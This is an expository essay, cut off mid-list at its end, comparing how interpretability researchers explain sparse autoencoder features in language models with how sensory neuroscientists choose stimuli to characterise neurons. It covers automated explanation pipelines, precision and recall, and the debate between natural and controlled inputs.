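# Choosing inputs to find out what language model features respond to: lessons from sensory neuroscience

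## What features are and how their explanations go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers set by training, not on rules written by its developers. Working out what those numbers do is called interpretability. Much of this work consists of taking one quantity inside the model, called a feature, and finding out which texts make it rise. Researchers usually collect texts on which the feature is high and look for what they share. There are far too many features for people to do this themselves, so researchers mostly have another language model look for what the texts share.

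Sensory neuroscientists have done very similar work for much longer. They place an electrode near a cell in an animal's brain, show the animal something, count the cell's electrical impulses and try to say what the cell responds to. They have argued for decades about what to show the animal. The argument matters for language models because the same feature can seem to respond to two different things depending on which texts someone tried.

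### From text to features

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the lists and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for the word "bank" come to depend on whether the sentence has already mentioned a river or a loan. These lists are the model's internal activity. In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google that interpretability researchers often use, the list passed between layers has 3,584 numbers for each token.

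A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs one number at each token. Neurons were the obvious units to explain first, but the results were disappointing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, in both artificial networks and brains. No simple sentence describes such a neuron, so researchers looked for units that were easier to describe.

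The most common replacement comes from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. Write $x$ for the model's list of numbers at one token. The SAE's encoder computes a much longer list $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ works as a template. The encoder measures how well $x$ matches the template, adds an offset from $b_{enc}$, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

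$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that typically fewer than 1% of the entries are above zero on any one input. Its SAE expands the 3,584 numbers into 16,384 entries, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with 131,072 entries.

Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and its value at a token is its activation there. The word "feature" also covers neurons and any other direction in the internal activity whose strength can be measured for any input. To give a whole text a single activation, Tan and colleagues average its three highest token activations, while others take only the highest. Nobody decides in advance what a feature will stand for, so a feature such as 13143 has no label after training, and someone has to find one.

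### What "selective" means for a brain cell

The classic vocabulary comes from research on vision. For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) shone small shapes of light onto the retinas of anaesthetised cats while recording from single cells in the visual cortex. For most cells, they found a restricted area of the retina where light changed the cell's firing. They called this area the cell's receptive field, a term they took from earlier work on the retina. Later authors also use the term more loosely for the whole range of stimuli that affects a cell.

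One of Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded weakly to a small round spot in the middle of its receptive field and not at all to a large spot covering the whole field. It responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light but not to the same slit turned horizontal. They explained this by the field's layout, in which light excites the cell along a vertical strip and suppresses it on either side. A vertical slit falls only on the strip, while a horizontal one also falls on the suppressing areas.

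A tuning curve plots a cell's average firing rate against the relevant stimulus parameters, as Butts and Goldman (2006) define it in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*. For that cell, the parameter is the angle of the slit, and the curve peaks at vertical. Butts and Goldman observe that people commonly label a cell by the stimulus at the peak, so this one would be called "a vertical cell" or "selective for" vertical lines.

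That phrase implies more than the experiment behind it usually supports. In *Characterizing neural selectivity in multidimensional sensory feature space*, Kim and Oh (2018) describe an example from touch. Many studies had classified cells in the touch area of the cortex as specific to painful stimuli because the cells responded to a pinch with forceps but not to the stroke of a brush. But forceps and brushes also differ in texture and in how the contact changes over time. When Kim and Oh used a wider set of stimuli, many of the supposed pain cells in mice turned out to respond to texture or to changes in the contact over time. The original recordings were sound, but two stimuli could not distinguish between explanations that predicted the same responses to both.

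### Why nobody can test everything

There are too many possible stimuli to solve this problem by showing them all. Li (2025), in *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*, calculates that a screen of 10 by 10 pixels with 10 grey levels each can show $10^{100}$ different images, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the universe.

There are also too many possible texts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of texts 20 tokens long, about the length of a short sentence, is $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than $10^{27}$. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, testing the remaining $10^{20}$ texts at the same speed would take more than 3,000 years.

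If a cell just added up a fixed contribution from each pixel, about a hundred measurements would determine its response to all $10^{100}$ images. But visual neurons are nonlinear, so what one part of the image contributes can depend on the rest. *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision* estimates that a complete test would take around $10^{1000}$ stimuli and argues that, without one, responses to a small set of simple patterns are not guaranteed to carry over to natural scenes. Language models pose the same problem. An SAE's encoder is nearly linear in $x$, but $x$ itself depends on the text in a very nonlinear way, and one "not" early in a sentence can change everything after it. Every explanation of a feature is therefore an extrapolation from a tiny sample of the possible inputs.

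### Two ways for an explanation to fail

An explanation is a statement, usually one sentence, of which inputs activate a feature. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat an explanation as picking out a set of strings, and test the claim that the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to that set. The set is infinite in principle ("years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2001" but also "the year before 2002"), so any test has to use a finite set in its place. It helps to treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. They grade a label as weak evidence if its only support is a selection of activating examples.

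Suppose a feature activates only on the word "please". A researcher reads twenty texts that activate it, finds courteous emails, and explains the feature as "polite requests".

| Text | Polite request? | Feature active? | Verdict on "polite requests" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could you please send the file? | yes | yes | fits |
| Would you be so kind as to send the file? | yes | no | false negative |
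| The verdict will please nobody. | no | yes | false positive |
| Send the file now. | no | no | fits |

A false positive is an input that activates the feature when the explanation implies it should not, and a false negative is one that fails to activate it when the explanation implies it should. "Polite requests" is a spurious explanation. It matched the texts the researcher looked at only because politeness and the word "please" occurred together in them. The pinch that looked like pain is an example of the same mistake.

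Two fractions summarise the errors. Precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation, and recall is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the feature. Suppose 50 of 100 office emails are polite requests, and "please" appears in 48 of those and in one of the other 50. The feature activates on the 49 emails containing "please", so precision is 48/49, about 0.98, and recall is 48/50, or 0.96. The explanation "polite requests" looks very accurate. With 25 texts of each kind in the table, precision and recall both drop to 0.50, even though only the inputs have changed.

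False negatives are especially easy to miss because they do not activate the feature, so a list of activating texts cannot contain one. Kim and colleagues found one in feature 13143, which activated on "station", "static" and "Stanford". The explanation "words starting with 'sta'" matches every example, but the feature does not activate on "state", which has a feature of its own. An expert noticed this only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

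Explanations are often inaccurate even when they score well. Huang and colleagues tested explanations of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 had written the explanations, and each had scored at least 0.8 in GPT-4's own evaluation. For each neuron, they gathered sentences that fit the explanation and sentences that activated the neuron. The average recall was 0.64 and the average precision 0.50 (the paper swaps the two names). A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A "color-related words" neuron responded to violet and pink but not to magenta. Within this high-scoring group, higher scores from GPT-4 were not associated with better results (correlation −0.1).

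Those explanations date from 2023 and were of neurons, which are hard to describe anyway. Kim and colleagues had three experts judge SAE features with explanations from newer models, and the experts' sessions ended with 45 to 51% of the 16,384 features marked as well explained. This range supports only a rough estimate of about half, because each expert gave a final category by hand to only about a hundred features and a classifier used those judgements to label the rest. When checked against a slower labelling of 233 features, the classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, while the labels the experts gave by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65. The experts attributed most of the other half to features whose 20 examples showed no coherent pattern, which rewording the explanation would not fix.

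Faulty labels also affect later work, because researchers reuse them as an answer key. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 feature descriptions that an automatic judge had scored zero against existing labels. The existing label was at fault in 43.5% of cases, and only 27% were plain errors by the model under test. The sample included only descriptions scored zero, so it doesn't give an overall rate of bad labels, but it shows that many of a model's apparent errors can come from the labels used to score it.

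### What is easier in a model, and what is harder

Recording from a model is much easier than recording from a brain. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the advantages in his note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), with image networks mostly in mind. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like, and they routinely use millions. There is no recording noise or fatigue, and anyone can check the results later on the same, unchanged neurons. Hubel and Wiesel, by contrast, based their 1959 account on 45 cells and needed two to nine hours with each.

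The absence of noise makes features easier to test than brain cells. A brain cell gives a different response each time it meets the same stimulus, which is why a tuning curve plots averages. For cells in the visual cortex, Butts and Goldman use a variance equal to the mean, so a stimulus that evokes four impulses on average will often evoke two or six. Experimenters therefore have to use some of their limited recording time on repeats. In a model, each text has to be shown only once (as long as the software runs the same way each time), so every run can test a new one.

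Researchers can also edit a model by switching a unit off or setting it to any value, then watch what the model does. This shows a feature's effects, which need not match what activates it. Huang and colleagues swapped neurons' values between prompts such as "The year after Y is", with different years for Y, and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in the neurons' explanations through to the model's answer.

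Light has physical axes such as angle, size, brightness and speed, so a neuroscientist can vary one and hold the others still. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, could turn a slit of light by a few degrees and watch the response climb as it neared vertical. Text is discrete and has no obvious counterpart to these axes, which makes it harder to vary one property at a time. Nothing lies halfway between "please" and "kindly", and swapping one for the other changes the length, frequency and register of the wording all at once. The name of a property can also be ambiguous. "Portuguese" may mean text in Portuguese or text about Portuguese, so Tan and colleagues include English passages about the language among their test texts.

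Abundant, noiseless recording therefore removes the limits that most constrained neuroscience, but researchers must still choose which stimuli to use. After about two hours with fixed lists of examples, one of Kim and colleagues' experts asked for a way to type in a text and see whether the feature activated. Researchers in both fields disagree about which inputs to try. Some would use inputs the system normally receives, some would vary one property at a time, and others would search for whatever activates the feature most strongly or write new texts to expose errors in the current explanation.

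## The case for natural inputs

Sensory neuroscientists ultimately want to know how the brain handles what an animal meets in its surroundings. Yet in *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) observed that most ideas about sensory processing came from simple stimuli that vary along a few chosen dimensions, like Hubel and Wiesel's slits of light. They argued that researchers also needed natural stimuli, such as photographs and films of ordinary scenes.

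One reason to use natural inputs is that brain circuits evolve and develop in a particular environment. They may have properties suited to its regularities, and a stimulus without those regularities may never engage them. Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, found that experience shapes the primary visual cortex (V1) in this way. Neurons in V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, needed normal visual experience after the animal's eyes opened to become sensitive to the structure of natural scenes beyond their receptive fields.

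The other part of the case is that neurons respond nonlinearly, so their responses to simple stimuli need not carry over to natural scenes. Researchers therefore have to guess where the important nonlinearities will appear. In his section of *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a joint review by Carandini, Demb and colleagues, Bruno Olshausen guesses that they will appear under stimuli the animal would actually encounter.

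Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, tested this idea in V1 cells of anaesthetised cats. They estimated which pattern of light and dark each cell responded to, then matched each photograph with a random image that had the same overall contrast and contained the cell's pattern just as strongly. If only the pattern mattered, a cell would respond equally to both. The 14 simple cells, which roughly add up the light and dark in their receptive fields, showed no significant difference. In the 14 complex cells in the comparison, which respond to an edge whichever side is bright, responses rose more steeply with the pattern's contrast in photographs than in random images. In further tests, the researchers traced this effect to the way coarse and fine detail line up in photographs to form edges.

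This gives Felsen and Dan limited support. The photographs changed how strongly complex cells responded to a pattern, even when the experimenters had derived that pattern from gratings (striped stimuli). Someone who had used only gratings would have found roughly the right pattern but underestimated the response to it in a real scene. Jack Gallant's section of the review by Carandini and colleagues describes a similar result in V1. What excited a cell looked much the same with gratings and natural images, but what suppressed it changed in complicated ways.

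Natural scenes may also reduce the noise that makes experimenters repeat their stimuli. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* reports that noise in cat V1 depends on the stimulus. Natural images that moved as if the cat's eyes were scanning them produced few impulses but highly reproducible activity inside the cells.

### Finding the inputs that produce any response

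Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, gives a more practical reason to use natural stimuli. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. One measurement along each axis is enough to characterize a linear cell, and any complete set of axes will do, whether spots or gratings.

Testing neurons along chosen axes of the stimulus space stops working more than one synapse away from the sense organ. Neurons there may be so narrowly tuned that most directions in the space produce no response, or so nonlinear that the response to a combination of stimuli has little to do with the responses to its parts. Random noise avoids the need to choose axes, but any particular image almost never appears in it. Noise has worked well in the retina and for broadly tuned V1 cells with simple nonlinearities, but in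 V4, a later visual area, it misses important parts of what the cells are selective for. For such cells, Victor describes natural images as a shortcut to the small region of the space where a response is possible.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to text. Suppose a feature activates only on "Supreme Court", and that each word is one token in a vocabulary of 50,000. In a random string of tokens, that pair has a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of appearing at any given position. A researcher who fed the model 10 million random tokens would expect to see the pair 0.004 times. In 10 million tokens of news, it would probably appear hundreds of times.

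Victor also thinks that natural and artificial stimuli are less different than they look, because natural images come from physical processes that obey rules. Researchers know some of the resulting regularities. For example, the power in natural images falls with the square of spatial frequency (the fineness of the detail). But images with only this property don't look natural, so the known regularities are far from a full description. This makes it hard to work out which property of a photograph made a cell fire.

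### Averaging the stimuli that made a cell fire

The standard way to get from responses to a receptive field is the spike-triggered average (a spike is one electrical impulse). In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Show the cell a long sequence of random images in which every pixel varies independently around a mean grey.
2. Each time the cell fires, save the image that came just before.
3. Average the saved images pixel by pixel, counting brightness as the difference from the mean.

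A pixel that has no effect on the cell is bright before some spikes and dark before others, so its average is about zero. A pixel that excites the cell when bright tends to be bright before spikes, so its average is positive. Together, the averages form a picture of what drives the cell.

Write $s$ for the list of pixel values in one image, $r$ for the response, and $E$ for the average over all images shown. Weighting each image by its response gives $a = E[r\,s]$. If the cell is linear with weights $g$, then $r = g^{T}s$ and

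$$a = E[s\,s^{T}]\,g = C\,g$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of pixels varies together. With independent pixels of equal variance, $C$ only rescales $g$, and the average has the right shape. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so $C$ mixes each pixel's weight with those of its neighbours. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, set out the usual remedy, which is to multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

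$$g = C^{-1}a$$

Two variables are enough to see how this works. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and let the unit's response be exactly $x_1$. The average for $x_1$ is $E[x_1 x_1] = 1$ and the average for $x_2$ is $E[x_1 x_2] = 0.8$, so $a = (1,\ 0.8)$. The unit appears to respond to $x_2$ nearly as much as to $x_1$, although $x_2$ has no effect on it. The correction gives

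$$C^{-1}a = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the right answer.

The correction magnifies measurement errors. If the experimenter measures the second average as 0.75 instead of 0.80, the corrected result is about (1.11, −0.14), which is still usable. If the correlation is instead 0.99, the averages should be (1, 0.99), and an error of the same size, measuring the second as 0.94, changes the result to roughly (3.5, −2.5). The correction relies on cases where the two variables differ, and at a correlation of 0.99 they rarely differ by much.

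Natural images have this problem in many dimensions at once, and Lesica and colleagues warn that noise can dominate the corrected estimate. Researchers usually respond by leaving out the directions in which the images vary least, but they have to decide how many to leave out. Yang Dan acknowledges in the review by Carandini and colleagues that this choice directly affects how fine a pattern the cell appears to respond to.

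Removing the correlations is not always enough. Natural light intensities are not spread symmetrically around their mean, and for a cell that fires only above a threshold, this can distort the average even when the stimulus values are uncorrelated. Lesica and colleagues compare the problem to stimulating one eye more often than the other and then counting the total spikes from each. Dividing each count by the number of presentations would fix that, and their correction is similar. It gives more weight to stimuli that are rare among those of the same overall magnitude. In simulations with a known receptive field, this method recovered the field where the covariance correction alone did not.

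### What the correction takes for granted

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, objected that all such corrections assume the form of the computation that the experiment is supposed to discover. When a stimulus property correlates with spikes, the cell may be responding to that property or to something else that occurs with it. An analyst can easily tell which in a simple system whose form is known, but has to assume a form first when it is unknown.

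The two-variable case shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the response is $x_1^2$, so the unit responds equally to bright and dark. If the variables have a symmetric (Gaussian) distribution, positive and negative values cancel and the average is (0, 0). Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ leaves it at (0, 0), so the unit appears to respond to nothing. Complex cells cause this problem. Researchers handle them with a related method that examines the covariance of the stimuli before spikes, but that method usually relies on its own model of the cell.

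Supporters of natural stimuli reply that they can state the model openly and test it. In the procedure Gallant describes, researchers choose a model, fit it to a cell's responses to natural films, and check its predictions on the 5 to 10% of the data they set aside. By this test, the best conventional models in 2005 predicted about 40% of the explainable variance (the part that is not noise) in V1 responses and around 10% in V4.

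Olshausen combined the 30 to 40% of variance explained with an estimate that experimenters had missed as much as 60% of V1 neurons, mostly those that rarely fire, and concluded that up to 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. Rust and Movshon took the poor predictions to show only that the fitted models left out mechanisms already discovered with artificial stimuli, such as the way cells scale down their responses when contrast is high. The poor predictions can't settle this, because a model that omits known mechanisms would predict badly whether or not there were also unknown ones.

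Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Model Constrained by Visual Hierarchy Improves Prediction of Neural Responses* (Antolík, Hofer and colleagues, 2016) fitted a whole population of V1 neurons together, using the fact that nearby neurons share inputs. Convolutional neural networks, a kind of deep network designed for images, assume less about the cell. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* lists them among the best methods for predicting responses to arbitrary images, but adds that the patterns inside the fitted networks are often noisy and hard to interpret. A more flexible model therefore addresses the objection that earlier models assumed too much, but researchers can then have a second network to explain.

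Rust and Movshon conceded that natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry. Most features in a language model fit that description.

### Words that occur together

Language has correlations too, as between "please" and politeness in the office emails. The explanation "polite requests" makes the same error as the (1, 0.8) result, because it gives politeness most of the credit that belongs to "please".

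In principle, a researcher could apply the same correction by giving every token in the vocabulary a variable that records whether the text contains it. With 50,000 tokens, the covariance matrix $C$ would have about 1.25 billion distinct entries. Some words would also always occur together in the sample. If every text with "Faso" also has "Burkina", and the reverse, their correlation is exactly 1 and $C$ has no inverse, so the correction cannot separate their effects. Features have one advantage here, because their activations are recorded token by token. The researcher can see that the feature rises at "Faso" and not at "Burkina", but not whether it would still rise at "Faso" without "Burkina" before it. The correction would also assume that each word makes a fixed contribution, which is a poor description of a language model.

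Researchers who study language in the brain have also debated whether to use natural inputs. Hamilton and Huth (2018), in *The Revolution Will Not Be Controlled*, objected that most experiments used isolated words or simple sentences. They argued that natural speech has many advantages and that modern statistical methods can reduce its drawbacks. Theunissen and Elie (2014) argued that natural sounds are the best way to probe the computations behind understanding speech or appreciating music. Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016), in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, used natural speech to map how areas across the cortex respond to meaning. A spoken story contains sound, grammar and meaning, so researchers can test many hypotheses on one set of brain data, as long as they can separate properties that tend to occur together.

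### Explaining features from a corpus

The case for natural inputs is in one way stronger for language models than for brains, because researchers can often sample the text a model learned from, or something close to it, while a neuroscientist can only approximate what a cat has seen in its life. SAE features are also learned from the model's activity on natural text, and each feature exists because it helped to reconstruct that activity.

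In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automated version of this approach for neurons in GPT-2. They showed excerpts on which a neuron was active to GPT-4 and asked it for a short explanation. Huang and colleagues later found these explanations very unreliable. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced delphi, an open pipeline that generates explanations for SAE features in the same way, at a much larger scale.

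The pipeline runs the model on 10 million tokens of web text, in blocks of 256 tokens, and records where each feature activates. For each feature, it then selects 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. It gives these to another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asks for a concise description of the pattern. One feature's excerpts included "return", "retreat", "circle back" and "regression". Llama's explanation began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and later mentioned returning or reversing. Writing explanations for a million features this way costs about $200.

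This procedure resembles the spike-triggered average in that both collect the inputs that accompanied a response and look for what they share. But the average measures each pixel relative to its mean over all images, while a list of activating excerpts includes no such baseline. If most of the excerpts come from news articles, the explainer has to rely on its general knowledge of text to judge whether that is unusual. The procedure also has no step equivalent to multiplying by $C^{-1}$.

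The choice of corpus determines which features get an explanation. Of the roughly 131,000 features in one SAE for Gemma-2-9b, 15% never activated in the 10 million tokens, and about 30% activated no more than 200 times. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a corpus closer to the model's training data, those figures fell to 1% and 15%. The features that did activate got similar scores with either corpus. Natural text varies, so a feature that never activates in one sample may activate in another.

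### Scoring the explanations

The pipeline then tests each explanation on other excerpts. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read an explanation and a text and predict the neuron's activation at every token, then scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually ran it on only a few excerpts per neuron or feature, mostly ones with strong activations.

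Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation of a feature should mainly distinguish texts that activate it from texts that don't. In their detection test, a scoring model uses the explanation to predict whether the feature activates anywhere in each excerpt. In a related test, fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the activating ones. Guessing is right about half the time in either test. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama costs roughly $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 or more by simulation. Fuzzing scores also correlated best with human ratings of 81 explanations (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection).

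For the same large SAE, the median scores were 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Explanations assigned to features at random scored 0.51 on both. When people wrote explanations for 100 features, their median scores were 0.74 and 0.75, almost the same as Llama's. So the excerpts, the scorer or the features themselves probably limit the scores for these features, rather than the explainer's skill.

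The tests can disagree sharply. One feature activates on verbs in phrases such as "is needed", and its explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised the right verbs once they were marked. It scored only 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because many English sentences contain a verb that fits the explanation, whether or not the feature activates on it.

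Even a high detection score can be misleading, because the tests use equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts, whereas Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical SAE feature below 0.01%. Suppose an explanation lets the scorer classify 99% of both kinds of excerpt correctly, for a detection score of 0.99. If 100 of a million ordinary excerpts activate the feature, the scorer finds 99 of them but also selects about 10,000 that don't. Only about 1% of the excerpts it selects activate the feature.

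### The pipeline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this basic procedure. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied the detection and fuzzing tests to a smaller Llama model and got nearly the same medians, 0.75 and 0.76. Average precision was 0.85 but recall was only 0.64, which the paper attributes to writing explanations from the strongest examples alone. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) added tests to delphi that skip the explanation and score a feature directly from its excerpts. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the existing approach for image models as showing an explainer the images with the highest activations. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model judges existing explanations against marked corpus excerpts and rejects features whose marked words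 have unrelated meanings.

The most recent pipelines sample more evenly and rely less on a single model. Kim and colleagues took excerpts from four levels of activation strength and compared explanations from three language models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used excerpts from one set of articles to write explanations and excerpts from a separate set to test them, and had two models test each other's explanations.

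| Pipeline | Excerpts for writing the explanation | Explainer | Scorer | Non-activating excerpts in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40, usually from the whole range of strengths | Llama 3.1 70B | usually the same model | 100 at random |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 for Llama, five from each quarter of the range | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.1 70B | at random |
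| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | up to 10 of the strongest, plus five from each quarter | Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B | each tests the other's | 50 at random, plus up to 50 harder ones |

Kim and colleagues also tested replacing their experts with the scores. They applied fixed cut-offs to the scores and compared the results with their slower labelling of 233 features. The cut-offs rated 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well-explained and correctly identified only 10%, while the experts' sessions identified 67 to 87%. The gap is large, although the cut-offs were default settings meant for screening and stricter ones might have done better.

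The harder examples in the last row of the table are an improvement. They are excerpts in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active, so an explanation that describes only the general topic should do worse on them than on random text. But they still come from the same articles as the other examples. If "Faso" always follows "Burkina" in those articles, no way of sampling them will show how the feature responds to "Faso" after a different word.

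## The case for controlled inputs: parameter sweeps and minimal pairs

If "Faso" always follows "Burkina" in a corpus, a researcher can write a sentence where it doesn't and see whether a feature that responds to the pair still activates. With all controlled inputs, the experimenter changes one property and keeps everything else as constant as possible. Any change in the response must then come from that property or from something the experimenter failed to keep constant. Neuroscientists learned much of what they know about the early visual cortex this way, and some think natural images can't replace controlled ones.

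### What a tuning curve adds

Hubel and Wiesel turned a slit of light from vertical to horizontal and found that one cell's response depended on the angle. Measurements at only two angles can't show how the response varies with angle. Suppose two cells both fire 40 times a second to a vertical slit and never to a horizontal one, but tilting the slit 20 degrees from vertical cuts the first cell's rate to 5 and the second's only to 35. Both are "vertical cells", but they would respond very differently to most edges in a real scene. A tuning curve with a measurement every ten degrees shows the difference. It also predicts responses to untested angles, which later measurements can confirm or contradict.

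A sweep can also reveal a response that rises and then falls. Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, varied the size of patterns while recording from cells in V2, the visual area after V1. Responses generally fell once a pattern spread beyond the cell's receptive field. Someone who tested only one small pattern and one very large one could have recorded the same firing rate for both and concluded that size made no difference.

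Each curve describes the cell only under the conditions in which it was measured, so a curve for angle measured with one size of slit may not hold for another size. Testing every combination of ten values each for angle, size, contrast, speed and position would take 100,000 stimuli, or about 28 hours at one second each, far longer than Hubel and Wiesel spent on any cell. Experimenters therefore need a model that combines a few curves to predict the cell's response to stimuli they haven't shown.

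### Building a model from simple stimuli

Rust and Movshon defended artificial stimuli by pointing to how researchers had built such a model for V1. In the tradition they describe, a physiologist treats the current model as a hypothesis, designs a stimulus to test it and changes the model if it fails. The first stimuli, such as bars, points of light and gratings, are simple enough to describe with a few numbers, and later ones are more complex.

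By about 1985 this work had produced what Rust and Movshon call the old standard model. A simple cell compares the image $s$ with one pattern of light and dark, called a filter, and fires only if the match is positive:

$$r = \max(0,\ g^{T}s)$$

A complex cell uses two filters with the same stripes, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of their outputs before the threshold for firing:

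$$r = (g_1^{T}s)^2 + (g_2^{T}s)^2$$

These cells tolerate small shifts in position because they sum the squares of two filter outputs. When a grating slides across the receptive field, the filters give $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the position of the stripes and $A$ depends on how well the stripes' angle and width match the filters. The sum of the squares is $A^2$ wherever the stripes fall.

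This model gave a credible account of responses to checkerboards, random-dot textures and even photographs. But it failed in several ways, and by 2005 researchers had made five additions to it.

| What the old model missed | What researchers added |
| --- | --- |
| Many cells respond to more aspects of a stimulus than one or two filters can capture | More filters, with more general rules for combining them |
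| A stimulus with no effect of its own can weaken the response to another, and responses level off at high contrast | Three controls that rescale the response according to brightness, contrast and timing |
| Responses depend on what the cell has recently seen | Adaptation to contrast |
| Patterns outside the receptive field suppress the response | A suppressive surround |
| Over less than about 50 milliseconds, real cells don't fire like a simple random process | A more realistic account of how cells produce spikes |

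Rust and Movshon point out that researchers discovered all five with synthetic stimuli and none with natural ones. That is a strong record, but it partly reflects how seldom anyone had used natural stimuli. They add that no one had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the improved model couldn't capture. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they also say that no method could yet fit every part of the model to a single cell, so no one could have found such a response.

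Rust and Movshon also argue, independently of the historical record, that natural images make a model's errors hard to diagnose. If researchers manage to fit the full model to a cell but its predictions for a film of a forest are wrong, they can't tell from the error which mechanism is missing, because contrast, movement and the surroundings of the receptive field all change together in the film. To find out, they have to design stimuli that change these things separately. Rust and Movshon therefore want researchers to build models with artificial stimuli and use natural images as the test that every model must eventually pass. They think it would be foolish to ignore the structure of natural images when designing the artificial stimuli.

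They also reject a shortcut that avoids recording from cells. Some theorists had calculated which filters would encode natural scenes best and compared the results with V1. Some of them assumed that the brain keeps as few cells active as possible, others that it makes the cells' responses statistically independent. The details of the filters depend on which goal is assumed, and nobody knows which one the brain satisfies. The calculations had also mostly produced filters like those of the old model's simple cells, with at most one or two of the later additions.

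Rust and Movshon concede that natural stimuli may be the best way to begin, but they are referring to a first phase of exploration, when researchers choose stimuli mostly because they work. In the second phase, researchers build and test models, and Rust and Movshon thought V1 research was fully in that phase by 2005.

The argument was still going on a decade later, at the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016). Movshon listed what lines, gratings and controlled textures had revealed and asked, "What more could a reasonable person want?" By contrast, Johannes Burge described the field as full of models that account very well for artificial stimuli but generalise poorly to natural ones. He also reported that processing rules worked out from natural stimuli predicted how people performed with classic artificial ones. The abstracts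 alone don't show how general either pattern is, but poor generalisation to natural stimuli is what one would expect if simple stimuli leave some mechanisms unused.

Other speakers described a compromise, which was to use realistic computer simulations. David Brainard used computer graphics to study how people see the colours of objects. The experimenter can change the lamp or the paint in a simulated scene, and the software computes the effect on every pixel. Roland Fleming said he had adopted realistic simulations reluctantly, because spots and gratings can't show why silk looks soft or honey looks runny.

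### Stimuli between gratings and photographs

Texture experiments take this compromise further by keeping some statistics of a photograph and randomising everything else. The method that Ziemba and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Pass a photograph of a texture through filters for four angles and four levels of detail, which roughly imitate V1 cells.
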